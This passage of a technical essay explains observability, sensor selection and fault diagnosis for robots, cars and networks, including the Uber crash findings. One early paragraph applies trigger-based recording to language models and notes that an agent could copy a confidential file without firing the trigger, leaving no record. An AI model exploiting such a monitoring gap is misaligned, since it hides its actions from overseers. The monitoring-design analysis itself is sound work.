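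Manufacturers objected that the longer recordings would need more memory and backup power. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety argued that the changes were small and the delay unnecessary. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) phases in the requirement, from 25% of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles in September 2028 to 100% in September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

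The same method would make detailed records of a language model practical. Twenty seconds of activations from the 80-layer model take up 1.3 GB, and an operator could hold them in a buffer and save them only when a trigger fires. But the trigger is itself a monitor that reads only a small set of measurements, so it can miss events. A car's recorder doesn't save data from a near miss. Similarly, if an agent copies a confidential file without setting off the trigger, the buffer overwrites the evidence.

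Replaying a buffer of inputs also requires a saved state to start from. If the robot keeps its last 20 seconds of inputs but last saved its full state a minute ago, the 40 seconds of inputs in between are missing and nobody can replay the run. *Availability Guarantee for Deterministic Replay Starting Points in Real-Time Systems* (2003) addresses this problem. The robot could, for example, save its state every ten seconds and always keep a saved state that falls within the buffer.

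### Automated driving and the EU AI Act

After a crash involving an automated car, investigators also need to know whether a person or the software was driving. According to Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, a UN working group on data storage for such cars aims for records that help establish the cause of a crash and identify the status of both the automated system and the driver. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes provisions on data storage, and the UN (2021) calls it the first regulatory step for automated driving. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, described continuing work on the data requirements for a broader UN regulation.

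Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under an amending law, the Act's high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). Article 12 gives the purposes of the logs, but it lists what they must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Developers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events an investigator would need, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can look up the 88 parameters to record.

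## When a few measurements determine the rest

Replay recovers unrecorded variables by running the software again. A monitor can also recover some unmeasured variables while the system is running, if it has the equations that link them to what it measures. In the earlier two-variable system, the new x is x + y, the new y is 0.1x − y, and the monitor receives only the sum of the two variables. One reading doesn't determine x or y, but the next sum equals 1.1 times the old x. The monitor can therefore divide the second reading by 1.1 to get the old x, then subtract that from the first reading to get the old y. It can then use the equations to calculate the current values of both.

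A measurement set can therefore leave out many variables and still determine them. Control engineers have an exact test for this.

### Kalman's test

The test is for linear systems, in which every rate of change is a sum of the variables multiplied by constants. Engineers write such a system as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x is the list of n state variables, dx/dt is their rates of change, u is the inputs and y is the measurements. A, B and C are matrices (tables of numbers). Each row of A shows how the state variables affect one variable's rate of change, the same row of B shows how the inputs affect that rate, and each row of C describes one sensor.

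The system has *observability* if someone who knows the matrices and the inputs can work out the whole state from the measurements over some finite time. Known inputs have a known effect, which the monitor can subtract, so set them to zero. The measurements are then Cx, their rate of change is CAx, the rate of change of that is CA²x, and so on. Each gives new equations for the same unknown x. Stacking the coefficients gives the observability matrix:

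O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CA^(n−1)]

The semicolons separate blocks of rows. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, each row that is a combination of the others. Rudolf Kalman's test is that the system is observable exactly when rank(O) = n, which means there are as many independent equations as unknowns. Adding higher powers of A would not raise the rank, because Aⁿ is always a combination of the lower powers.

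Let p be the delivery robot's position, v its speed and T its battery's temperature above that of the room. Suppose that the battery cools at a rate proportional to T and that temperature and motion don't affect each other. Then dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u and dT/dt = −kT, where u is the commanded acceleration and k is a positive constant. A position sensor has C = (1, 0, 0), so CA = (0, 1, 0) and CA² = (0, 0, 0). The matrix with these three rows has rank 2, but the test requires rank 3.

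| Sensors | Independent rows of O | Rank | What the monitor can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | 2 | Position and speed |
| Speed | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | Speed |
| Temperature | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | Temperature |
| Speed and temperature | (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 2 | Speed and temperature |
| Position and temperature | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 3 | All three |

The speed sensor can't determine the robot's position, because two robots 10 metres apart can drive at the same speed forever. A monitor could add up the speed readings to get the distance travelled, but it would still need one position reading for the starting point.

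These results depend on temperature and motion being independent. If a hot battery weakened the motor, so that dv/dt = u − cT for some constant c, then CA² would be (0, 0, −c) and the position sensor alone would recover all three variables. If driving warmed the battery instead, the thermometer would give the speed, but the position sensor still wouldn't give the temperature, because a sensor can reveal only variables that affect its reading.

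### Recovery with imperfect sensors

Kalman's test assumes exact readings. Suppose instead that each position reading has a typical error of 1 cm, that the errors are independent, and that the robot's speed is constant between readings. The difference between two readings then has a typical error of √2 cm, or about 1.4 cm. The monitor divides that difference by the time between the readings to get the speed, so the typical error in the speed is about 0.14 m/s for readings 0.1 seconds apart and about 0.014 m/s for readings 1 second apart.

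The second estimate is ten times more accurate but may come too late. In the earlier example of a box in the corridor, the robot was travelling at 1.5 m/s and had about 0.6 seconds to start braking. The faster estimate would arrive in time, and its error changes the calculated stopping distance by about 0.2 metres, which is tolerable when the robot has 0.9 metres to spare.

Engineers measure how strongly the readings determine the state with the *observability Gramian*:

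W(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(Aᵀτ) Cᵀ C e^(Aτ) dτ

The matrix e^(Aτ) converts a starting state into the state τ seconds later when there are no inputs, and the superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. If two starting states differ by d, then dᵀW(t)d is the squared difference between their measurements, added up over t seconds. If this total is zero, no sensor of that kind can distinguish the two states, however precise it is, and if the total is tiny, sensor error will probably hide the difference.

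Suppose two robots start from the same place with speeds that differ by 0.1 m/s. Their positions differ by 1 cm after 0.1 seconds, which is no more than the sensor's error, and by 10 cm after a second. Over a window of t seconds, the Gramian gives a total squared difference of 0.01 × t³/3, so a window ten times as long makes the total a thousand times as large. If the robots differ only in battery temperature, the total is zero however long the window is.

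To compare sensor sets, engineers reduce the Gramian to one number. *State-Robust Observability Measures for Sensor Selection in Nonlinear Dynamic Systems* (2023) lists several, including the smallest eigenvalue, the determinant and the trace. The smallest eigenvalue measures how well the sensors detect the combination of variables they detect worst. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, can be high when the sensors can't detect one of the variables at all. For the robot's position sensor over one second, the trace is 1.33 even though the smallest eigenvalue and the determinant are both zero. Most of these numbers also depend on the units, so engineers have to decide how many degrees of error matter as much as a metre.

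The Gramian as written here doesn't include the size of sensor errors or random disturbances to the system. According to *Approximate Supermodularity of Kalman Filter Sensor Selection* (2019), observability alone may not guarantee good estimates. The paper scores sensor sets by the error in the estimates they produce.

### Recovering only what the question needs

A monitor that has to decide when to brake doesn't need the battery's temperature. *Functional observability* is the property that one chosen function of the state can be worked out from the measurements, even if the rest can't. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*, write the function as z = Fx, where each row of F describes one quantity of interest. The system is functionally observable exactly when

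rank [O; F] = rank(O).

In other words, the rows of F must add nothing to what the sensors already provide. For speed, F = (0, 1, 0). With a position sensor, O already contains that row, so adding F leaves the rank at 2 and the monitor can recover the speed. For temperature, F = (0, 0, 1), which raises the rank to 3, so the monitor can't recover it. If F includes every state variable, the condition becomes Kalman's test.

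The function can combine several variables. Suppose the robot follows a cart and a sensor measures the gap between them. The monitor can work out how fast the gap is closing but not how fast either vehicle is moving. It needs only the gap and the closing speed to judge whether they are about to collide, so this sensor would be a good choice even though half of the four-variable state (each vehicle's position and speed) is unrecoverable.

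The rank test requires a linear system with fixed, known matrices and known inputs. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (Darouach, 2026) extends the test to unknown inputs, such as a person leaning on the robot. Position readings still give the speed, because speed is the rate of change of position whatever causes the motion. But if a hot battery weakens the motor, position readings no longer give the battery's temperature, because a push could slow the robot in the same way.

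Engineers also use a weaker property, functional detectability. Zhang, Fernando and Darouach (2023) explain in *Functional Observability, Structural Functional Observability and Optimal Sensor Placement* that it only requires the estimate to approach the true value eventually. The robot's battery temperature meets this condition even without a thermometer. In the model, the battery cools to room temperature, so a monitor that always reports room temperature will eventually be right. Such a monitor would be of little use to a technician, because a battery fault that generates heat would make the model wrong.

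To compute the estimates, engineers usually build an *observer*, a program that runs a model alongside the system and corrects it with each measurement. An observer that estimates one function of the state can be smaller than one that estimates the full state. *Complete Characterization of Minimum-Order Functional Observers from Darouach to Luenberger* (Fernando, 2026) shows that the smallest possible observer tracks at most as many variables as the rank of O minus the number of independent sensors. For the robot with a position sensor, that limit is 2 − 1 = 1, so the observer needs to track only one variable to estimate the speed. *A Minimum-Order Functional Observer Beyond the Darouach and Luenberger Constructions* (Fernando, 2026) gives a general way to build small observers, including for some systems that are unobservable as a whole.

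### Finding sensors from a network's wiring

In a large network, engineers may not know the exact numbers in A but may still know which variables affect which. *Structural Systems Theory* (2020) calls a system structurally observable if at least one choice of numbers with the same pattern of zeros makes it observable. If one choice works, almost every other choice does too.

Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2013), in *Observability of Complex Systems*, use this pattern to choose sensors. Their method amounts to the following steps, although their own arrows point the other way:

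1. Draw an arrow from each variable to every variable whose rate of change it affects.
2. Group together variables that can all reach one another by following the arrows.
3. Find the groups with no arrow leading to another group.
4. Put a sensor on at least one variable in each of those groups.

For the robot, the only arrow between different variables runs from speed to position. Position and temperature are the groups with no arrows to other groups, so the method puts a sensor on each, as Kalman's test would suggest. Both sensors are necessary because a group with no arrows to other groups can't influence a sensor in another group. Liu, Slotine and Barabási found that sensors chosen this way were also sufficient in biochemical reaction systems.

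The sensors this method selects aren't sufficient in every system. Suppose two devices heat the battery, each at its own constant rate. Both have an arrow to the battery's temperature, so the method selects only a thermometer, but the thermometer shows only the devices' combined heating. This is an example of a *dilation*, a set of variables whose arrows lead to fewer variables and sensors in total than the set contains. If each device's heating faded at a different rate, later readings could be used to work out how much heat each one produced.

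Even a set that passes the structural test may be useless in practice. Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, caution that a minimum set of sensors doesn't guarantee a good reconstruction of the full state in higher-order systems. The robot's position sensor shows how bad the results can get. Suppose acceleration, and the rate at which acceleration changes, were also state variables, each driving the next in a chain that ends at position. One position sensor would make the whole chain observable. But with 1 cm errors and readings 0.1 seconds apart, simple differences between readings have these typical errors:

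- 0.14 m/s for speed, from two readings;
- 2.4 m/s² for acceleration, from three readings;
- 45 m/s³ for the rate of change of acceleration, from four readings.

The robot brakes at 1 m/s², so this estimate of acceleration couldn't show whether it was braking. Using more readings or a longer interval would help, but would again add delay. An accelerometer would be redundant by the structural test but very useful in practice. I'd use the structural test to rule out sensor sets that can't work, and the Gramian or the expected error to choose among the rest. *State observation and sensor selection for nonlinear networks* (2017) scores candidate sets by their degree of observability and reports that this works relatively well for nonlinear networks, although it gives no proof that it should.

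A minimum set also becomes insufficient if any one sensor is lost. *Minimum Sensor Placement for Robust Observability of Structured Complex Networks* (2015) describes one remedy, which is to combine two minimal sets that share no sensors, though this generally uses more sensors than necessary.

### Large networks with a few targets

Montanari and colleagues' 2022 paper extends the wiring approach to functional observability. An engineer marks the variables of interest as targets, then checks that every target has a path along the arrows to some sensor and that no target belongs to a minimal set of variables with a dilation.

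Estimating only the variables of interest can greatly reduce the number of sensors needed. In the metabolic networks that Montanari and colleagues analysed, recovering the full state requires monitoring 8–16% of the metabolites. If only 1% of the metabolites, chosen at random, need to be estimated, sensors on 0.17–0.24% are enough. A single well-placed sensor makes about 78–85% of the metabolites observable. These figures are based only on the networks' structure, so they don't show how accurate the estimates would be with real measurement errors.

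Using the fewest sensors can make the observer larger. In one of the paper's ten-variable examples, an observer with two sensors can estimate the target by tracking two variables. Without the second sensor, it can still estimate the target but has to track seven.

The researchers also simulated an attack on a standard test grid with 118 connection points, using sensors at 18 of them. The attacker replaced one sensor's readings with a copy of a neighbour's. To detect this, the researchers built 100 observers, each estimating the true reading from half of the sensors, and compared the estimates with the reading they received. After about a quarter of a second, the difference was large enough to detect the attack reliably. The method relies on the changes that follow a disturbance to the grid, and in this simulation a small disturbance coincided with the attack. A larger one could push the grid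 into a different operating state, which would require engineers to redesign the observers.

The 2022 paper called a network structurally functionally observable if at least one system with that wiring was functionally observable. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues showed that one example isn't enough, and redefined the property to require almost every such system to be functionally observable. They also found that adding a link can destroy the property, which can't happen with structural observability of the full state. In the battery, for example, one thermometer is enough to find the heating rate of a single constant heat source, but once a second source is connected, the readings give only the sum of the two rates.

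The second problem was a mathematical shortcut behind the wiring conditions. It replaces the powers of A in Kalman's matrix with a separate check for each value of λ:

rank [λI − A; C; F] = rank [λI − A; C]

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The only values of λ that matter are the eigenvalues of A, which describe how the system's natural patterns of change grow, decay or oscillate.

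The eigenvalue check wrongly implies that a battery thermometer alone can determine the robot's speed. At λ = 0, the rows of λI − A and C are (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, k) and (0, 0, 1). The first is the row for speed with its sign reversed, so adding F doesn't raise the rank. The check also passes at the other eigenvalue, −k. The full rank test correctly fails, because O has rank 1 and adding F raises it to 2.

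In 2024, Montanari and colleagues gave a counterexample of their own and worked out conditions under which the shortcut is valid. It always works for *diagonalizable* systems, which engineers can separate into patterns that evolve independently. The robot isn't diagonalizable, because its position keeps changing as long as it has any speed. Friction proportional to speed would make it diagonalizable, and the shortcut would then give the right answer.

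In *Generic Diagonalizability, Structural Functional Observability and Output Controllability* (2024), Zhang, Fernando and Darouach confirmed that the 2022 wiring conditions hold for networks in which almost every choice of numbers gives a diagonalizable system. This class includes networks in which every variable affects its own rate of change with an independent strength, so the conditions remain useful for many real networks. Both of Zhang and colleagues' corrections appeared in journals in 2025.

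*Unified Eigenvalue–Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems* (Fernando, 2026) then replaced the shortcut with a test that works for every finite-dimensional linear system, using powers of λI − A where necessary. For the robot with a thermometer, the relevant matrix at λ = 0 has rank 1. Adding the row for speed raises the rank to 2, so the test correctly shows that speed can't be determined from the measurements.

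### Reconstruction from a sensor's history

Nonlinear systems need a different test. *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems* (Kravaris, 2025) gives one based on a sensor's reading, its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on. If a formula in these quantities gives the chosen function near a particular state, the monitor can calculate the function's value there. Engineers derive the formula from the system's equations, as Kravaris does for two chemical reactors.

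Estimating repeated rates of change from noisy readings has the same problem as the chain above. A monitor can use earlier readings directly instead, which is the idea behind *delay embedding*. It represents the state by a list such as

(y(t), y(t − τ), y(t − 2τ), …)

where τ is a fixed delay. Suppose the robot patrols the corridor, repeating the same smooth back-and-forth motion. Its position alone doesn't show which way it is going, but its position now and a second ago usually will.

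Takens (1981) proved in *Detecting Strange Attractors in Turbulence* that if a smooth deterministic system stays within a set of states of dimension d, then for almost any smooth measurement, 2d + 1 readings at a suitable time spacing are enough to distinguish every state in the set. The patrol is a closed loop, which has dimension 1, so three readings are enough. With perfect readings the spacing could be very short, but in practice readings taken too close together differ by less than the sensor's error, so choosing the spacing involves the same compromise as the speed estimate.

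Delay embedding doesn't require the equations, but without them a pair of positions may identify the robot's state without giving its speed in metres per second. Converting the pair to a speed requires either the equations or a period in which another instrument measured the speed. The monitor can still predict the next position by finding similar pairs in past data and checking what followed. This fails if the robot enters a state unlike any in the data, and the amount of data needed to cover the possible states grows rapidly with the dimension of the state space. The theorem also assumes that there are no outside inputs, so a monitor of the robot's body would have to include the brake commands in its history.

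The rank test for whether a particular sensor is an exception to "almost any" requires the equations. The robot's position sensor is an exception because the independent battery temperature can't be recovered from any history of positions. Without the equations, analysts can look for warning signs, such as nearly identical histories with different outcomes. But if the battery stayed cool throughout the data, they would have no reason to suspect a missing variable.

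The same limit applies to the robot's software. An entry in the world model affects the robot's motion only if the planner acts on it. A camera error might add a nonexistent box to the world model, in a side passage that the robot never enters. The false entry may never change a brake command, and in that case no record of the robot's position and speed, however long and precise, would reveal it.

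## Measurements that tell one fault from another

Even when a fault changes how the robot moves, the motion may not show which fault it was. Position and temperature sensors are enough to reconstruct the whole state of the robot's body, but if the robot runs into a box, they can't show whether the camera, the software or the brake failed.

A system is *diagnosable* if every fault of interest leaves a pattern in the measurements that no other fault leaves. This doesn't require reconstructing the state. A technician deciding whether to replace the brake only needs measurements that differ between a worn brake and the other possible causes.

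### A fault table for the robot

Suppose the robot has failed to stop for a box. There are four possible causes, all equally likely, and only one of them is present:

- something blocked the camera;
- the camera had a clear view, but the perception software missed the box;
- the box was in the world model, but the planner chose to keep going;
- the planner commanded the brake, but the brake was worn.

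The table shows what four measurements would be in each case, with a healthy robot for comparison.

| Cause | Image quality | Box in world model | Brake command | Deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked camera | Poor | No | No | Low |
| Missed obstacle | Good | No | No | Low |
| Wrong plan | Good | Yes | No | Low |
| Worn brake | Good | Yes | Yes | Low |
| No fault | Good | Yes | Yes | Normal |

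A set of measurements can identify the cause if no two fault rows are the same in the columns it includes. Deceleration is low in all four fault rows, so it separates none of them. A fixed set needs all three of the other measurements:

- Only image quality separates a blocked camera from a missed obstacle.
- Only the world model separates a missed obstacle from a wrong plan.
- Only the brake command separates a wrong plan from a worn brake.

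Deceleration must still be measured to detect faults, because without it a robot with a worn brake looks the same as a healthy one. For four faults, you can find the smallest set of measurements by inspection, but for hundreds, engineers use set-covering algorithms.

### Choosing the next measurement

The robot needs all three instruments, but an investigator needs to read only two of them after an incident. The first is the world model. If it has no entry for the box, the cause is a blocked camera or a missed obstacle, and image quality shows which. If it has an entry, the brake command distinguishes between the two remaining causes.

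Checking image quality first would identify a blocked camera immediately, but three times out of four it would leave three possible causes. This order takes 2.25 readings on average and sometimes three.

The best first reading is the one that removes the most uncertainty. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of cause i. Four equally likely causes have an entropy of 2 bits. The candidate readings reduce it by different amounts:

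- The world model leaves two equally likely causes whatever the result. That is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the reading provides 1 bit.
- Image quality leaves no uncertainty a quarter of the time and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits the rest of the time. The average is 1.19 bits, so the reading provides 0.81 bits.
- The brake command also provides 0.81 bits, because it singles out one cause in four in the same way.
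- Deceleration provides nothing.

A yes-or-no reading can't provide more than 1 bit, so no other order can average fewer than two readings.

Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams proposed the general rule in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (1987). At each step, the investigator picks the measurement m that minimises the expected remaining entropy,

Σᵥ P(m = v) H(F | m = v)

where F is the fault and v runs over the possible results. The investigator then updates the probabilities and repeats. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, point out that de Kleer and Williams's method relies on a model that predicts how the system should behave. It compares the predictions with what each component actually did, then looks for the failures that would explain the differences. Engineers can usually write such a model for an electronic circuit, but it is much harder to write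 one for a trained network.

The best reading also depends on how common each fault is. If a worn brake accounts for 70% of failures to stop and the other three causes account for 10% each, the brake command provides 0.88 bits of information about the cause and the world model only 0.72. Starting with the brake command then takes 1.5 readings on average to find the cause, compared with two when starting with the world model.

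The choice also depends on how reliable each measurement is. Suppose the four causes are equally likely again, but the tool that reads the world model is wrong 10% of the time. The reading now provides only 0.53 bits, so it is better to check image quality or the brake command first.

De Kleer and Williams's rule, as written above, does not account for how long each measurement takes. Suppose reading the world model takes 100 milliseconds and each of the other measurements takes 10. Starting with the world model always takes 110 milliseconds. Checking image quality, then the brake command, and reading the world model only if necessary takes 67.5 milliseconds on average but 120 at worst. The second sequence is better for working through thousands of old incidents because its average is lower, but a live monitor with a deadline of 115 milliseconds has to start with the world model.

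### Faults that take time to appear

Some faults have no visible effect until something tests the faulty part. If the robot's brake wears out while it is patrolling an empty corridor, the robot may complete lap after lap exactly as it would with a good brake.

Meera Sampath and colleagues studied this kind of fault in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1995). They model a system as a finite-state machine, in which events move the system among a limited number of states. The monitor can't observe some of these events. A fault is diagnosable if the monitor can always detect it with certainty within a finite number of events after it occurs. A fault is not diagnosable if the system can continue indefinitely after it while producing the same observable events as a healthy system.

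In the patrol example, adding an instrument that measures deceleration isn't enough, because the robot may never need to brake. If engineers also program the robot to make a test stop at the end of each lap, the fault will show up within one lap. So whether a fault is diagnosable depends on what the system does as well as on its sensors. Even then, a person might step in front of the robot before the test stop, so a fault that is diagnosable in this sense can still be found too late.

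### Separating errors in a machine's decisions

The rows for a missed obstacle and a wrong plan each cover many software errors. Sparrow and colleagues identify four distinctions that testers need to make among these errors, and each requires different measurements.

To separate flawed perception from poor reasoning, testers need the sensor data that reached the perception software and the changes it made to the world model. They also need to know what a correct world model would contain and whether the software produced its result quickly enough. Suppose someone is pushing a box across a corridor. Perception failed if the camera frame shows the box but the world model has no entry for it, and reasoning failed if the entry is correct but the software predicts that the box will stay still.

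A choice is bad if it conflicts with the system's goals even though the system understands the situation completely and correctly. To tell a bad choice from poor reasoning, testers have to compare the conclusions that reached the planner with the real situation, then compare the chosen action with the goals. Some errors in those conclusions are harmless, such as labeling the box as a bin when the robot would brake for either. Testers therefore have to find out which errors affect the choice before they decide what to look for.

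A world model can also be incomplete rather than incorrect. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that brakes using wheel feedback about grip. Everything in its world model may be true, but it might brake much better on ice if the model also included temperature, recent weather or road surface type. The level of detail also matters, because knowing that it has been raining for half an hour is more useful than knowing that it rained sometime in the past week. Since checking each entry against the real world reveals only errors, testers may have to find gaps by adding the missing information and seeing whether the vehicle performs better.

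The last distinction is between a bad algorithm and bad training data. If every training picture labelled "cat" shows a house cat or a tiger, the system may fail to recognise a cougar even though its code has no error. To tell them apart, testers need access to the training examples and their labels, and may have to retrain the system with different algorithms and samples. Rare events are especially difficult because developers often repeat the few examples they have, and the system may learn the peculiarities of those examples. Testing it on examples held back from training then doesn't help much, because they look like the ones it trained on.

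A running robot can supply the data needed to distinguish faults in perception, reasoning and choice. But identifying an incomplete world model or poor training data generally takes experiments, so a live monitor can't be expected to recognise either just by reading more variables.

Testers also need to know whether they can fix a fault without making something else worse. Sparrow and colleagues illustrate this with a radar that detects movement. If the radar misses fast targets, its implementation is faulty, and engineers should be able to fix it. If it misses slow targets, they can make it more sensitive, but it will raise more false alarms. If a stationary target looks the same as its background, there may be no available design that can detect it.

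### What the logs showed in the Uber crash

Sparrow and colleagues discussed the Uber crash in June 2018, about three months after it happened. They suggested four possible explanations, which they described as speculative:

- The car mistook the pedestrian for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, which would be a perception error.
- It misjudged where she was in relation to the road, which would also be a perception error.
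- It predicted that she would be out of the way in time, which would be a reasoning error.
- It recognised the hazard but left the response to the driver, because such detections were so often false alarms.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 45 mph and first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. It tracked her until the crash without correctly predicting her path. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

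This rules out two rows of the robot's fault table. The sensors weren't blocked, because they detected her when the car was roughly 100 metres away. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared from 45 mph needs only about 34 metres to stop. The brakes weren't worn either, since investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance.

The car slowed slightly before the crash because it was approaching a planned right turn. Someone who saw only its speed might have concluded that it was reacting to the pedestrian. As with the robot, deceleration alone doesn't reliably show what happened inside the software.

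Both perception and reasoning failed. According to *Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the crash, the software reset its tracking each time it changed its classification of the pedestrian, and so failed to recognise that she was moving into the car's path. If that account is right, a log containing only the final label would have omitted much of the cause. Investigators needed the sequence of labels and the predicted path for each one.

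The software's eventual choice was a separate problem. It had correctly determined that a collision was imminent, but its designers had ruled out emergency braking when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash, and relied on the operator to take over. The software worked as designed, so comparing its behaviour with its specification could not have revealed this fault. The NTSB concluded that the design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

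The world model was incorrect because it contained the wrong label. It may also have been incomplete, since Smart Cities Dive reports that the system wasn't programmed to react to jaywalkers. Investigators can find the label the software chose in a log, but they also need the design to know which situations the software could represent.

Nobody can tell from the log of one trip whether the wrong labels came from a bad algorithm or bad training data. Uber told the NTSB that, after extensive changes, its software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). If so, the sensors had supplied enough information and Uber could have fixed the problem in software. But the claim came from Uber, and it doesn't establish which changes made the difference.

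The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, rather than any of these software errors. Video from a camera inside the car and her phone records showed that she had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber could have checked videos from earlier trips for inattention but rarely did. A diagnosis based only on the car's software would therefore have missed what investigators considered the main cause, even though the camera was already recording the operator's behaviour.

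### Simultaneous and unlisted faults

The robot's fault table assumes that only one thing goes wrong at a time. The Uber crash shows how unsafe that assumption can be.

Suppose the robot's camera is blocked and its brake is also worn. The image is poor, the world model has no entry for the box, and the planner never commands the brake. The measurements are the same as for a blocked camera alone, because the brake is never used. A technician might clean the camera and return the robot to service, and it would then hit the next box.

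Any one or more of the four faults could be present, which gives 15 combinations, but they produce only four patterns:

| Pattern in the fault table | Combinations that produce it |
|---|---|
| Blocked camera | 8 |
| Missed obstacle | 4 |
| Wrong plan | 2 |
| Worn brake | 1 |

Only the worn-brake pattern identifies a single combination. To separate the others, engineers have to test each part with an input they know is correct. They could put a box in the world model and check whether the planner commands the brake, then command the brake directly and measure the deceleration.

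An unlisted fault can also produce the same pattern as a listed one. On a wet floor, the robot would have a good image, an entry for the box, a brake command and low deceleration, just as it would with a worn brake. The technician might replace a working brake. Measuring wheel rotation could separate the two causes, since the wheels may lock on a wet floor but will keep turning if the brake is worn. However, someone would have to consider wet floors first to know that this measurement is needed.

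Sometimes an unlisted fault produces a pattern that isn't in the table. The three yes-or-no measurements have eight possible combinations, and the table uses only four. For example, no listed fault explains why the planner would command the brake when the world model had no entry for the box. A monitor that finds this combination should report an unknown fault instead of choosing the closest row. The two-reading method would miss it because, after finding no entry in the world model, the investigator would check image quality and never look at the brake command. Reading fewer measurements therefore makes it harder to notice that the list of faults is incomplete.

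Antonante and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown failure mode" to each component, so that designers don't have to describe every fault in advance. This can help engineers locate the faulty component. But if an unknown fault can produce any pattern of measurements, it can produce the same pattern as a known fault, and no set of measurements will reliably separate the two.

### Faults in a driving system's perception

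Antonante and colleagues extend the fault table to cover simultaneous faults by making each row a set of faults. Their measurements are the results of tests that compare different parts of a system. They call a system κ-diagnosable if the results always identify every fault when there are at most κ.

Suppose a car uses a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to detect the same obstacle. If the camera and lidar disagree and the radar hasn't been checked, either of them could be wrong. If the lidar and radar agree with each other but not with the camera, the camera must be faulty, assuming there is only one fault. But the results would be the same if the lidar and radar had both missed the obstacle. These comparisons can therefore identify one faulty sensor but not two, which makes the system 1-diagnosable but not 2-diagnosable.

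When each test compares two things and may pass if both are faulty, a system with N possible faults can be κ-diagnosable only if κ is at most (N − 1)/2 and each possible fault appears in at least κ tests. Redundancy therefore helps diagnosis, even though a minimal set of measurements is meant to have as little of it as possible.

The researchers applied this to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. They monitored the obstacle detectors for the camera, lidar and radar, along with the software that combines their results. Each of these four modules produces a list of obstacles, and each list could have a missing or nonexistent obstacle, a wrong position or a wrong type. Eighteen tests compared the lists in pairs. How many simultaneous faults the tests could identify depended heavily on how reliable they were:

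- If a test fails whenever anything it checks is faulty, the system is 5-diagnosable.
- If a test may pass when everything it checks is faulty, the system is 3-diagnosable.
- If a test may pass when anything it checks is faulty, even a single fault may be impossible to identify.

The third kind of test is the easiest to build, but assuming it gives the weakest mathematical guarantee. The researchers assumed this kind of test for one of their own methods.

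For their experiments, they collected 1,650 snapshots from ten kinds of scenario, including a hidden pedestrian, an overturned truck and turkeys walking into the road. They used 1,320 for training, 165 for validation and 165 for testing. The table gives the accuracy of four methods that use a single snapshot.

| Method | Identifying faulty outputs | Identifying faulty modules | Detecting any fault |
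|---|---|---|---|
| Blame everything covered by a failed test | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame the least reliable source | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Find the smallest set of faults that explains the results | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Find the most probable set of faults | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% |

The probabilistic method was best at identifying faulty outputs, but a simple ranking of the sources by reliability was better at identifying faulty modules. The probabilistic method was the worst of the four at detecting that a fault existed, because it could dismiss a failed test as a false alarm. A system might therefore use a simple rule to raise the alarm and a more complicated one to work out the cause.

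These figures may overstate performance in new situations. The researchers split the snapshots at random, so a test snapshot could have been taken only 0.3 seconds before or after a training snapshot. Accuracy also counts every fault the method correctly reports as absent. In one comparison, 85% of the faults the probabilistic method reported were real, but it found only 67% of the faults present.

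The researchers also tested a scenario absent from the training data, in which a deer crosses the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera didn't, and this disagreement raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's view, and the camera and lidar both missed it. Because those two sensors agreed, the alarm stopped while the danger was still there. In ten further runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision. The probabilistic method took about 0.8 milliseconds per snapshot to work out the faults, so computing time wasn't an obstacle.

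### Sensors for a rocket engine

Yes-or-no tests don't record how far a reading has moved. Suppose one engine fault raises a temperature by four times its normal variation and a pressure by twice its normal variation, and another fault does the reverse. Either fault would make both readings fail their tests, so the test results couldn't distinguish the faults, but the sizes of the changes easily could. If each fault were only a quarter as large, the differences between their readings would be smaller than the normal variation, and the faults would be hard to tell apart. So a set of sensors may be able to identify a fault only after it has become serious.

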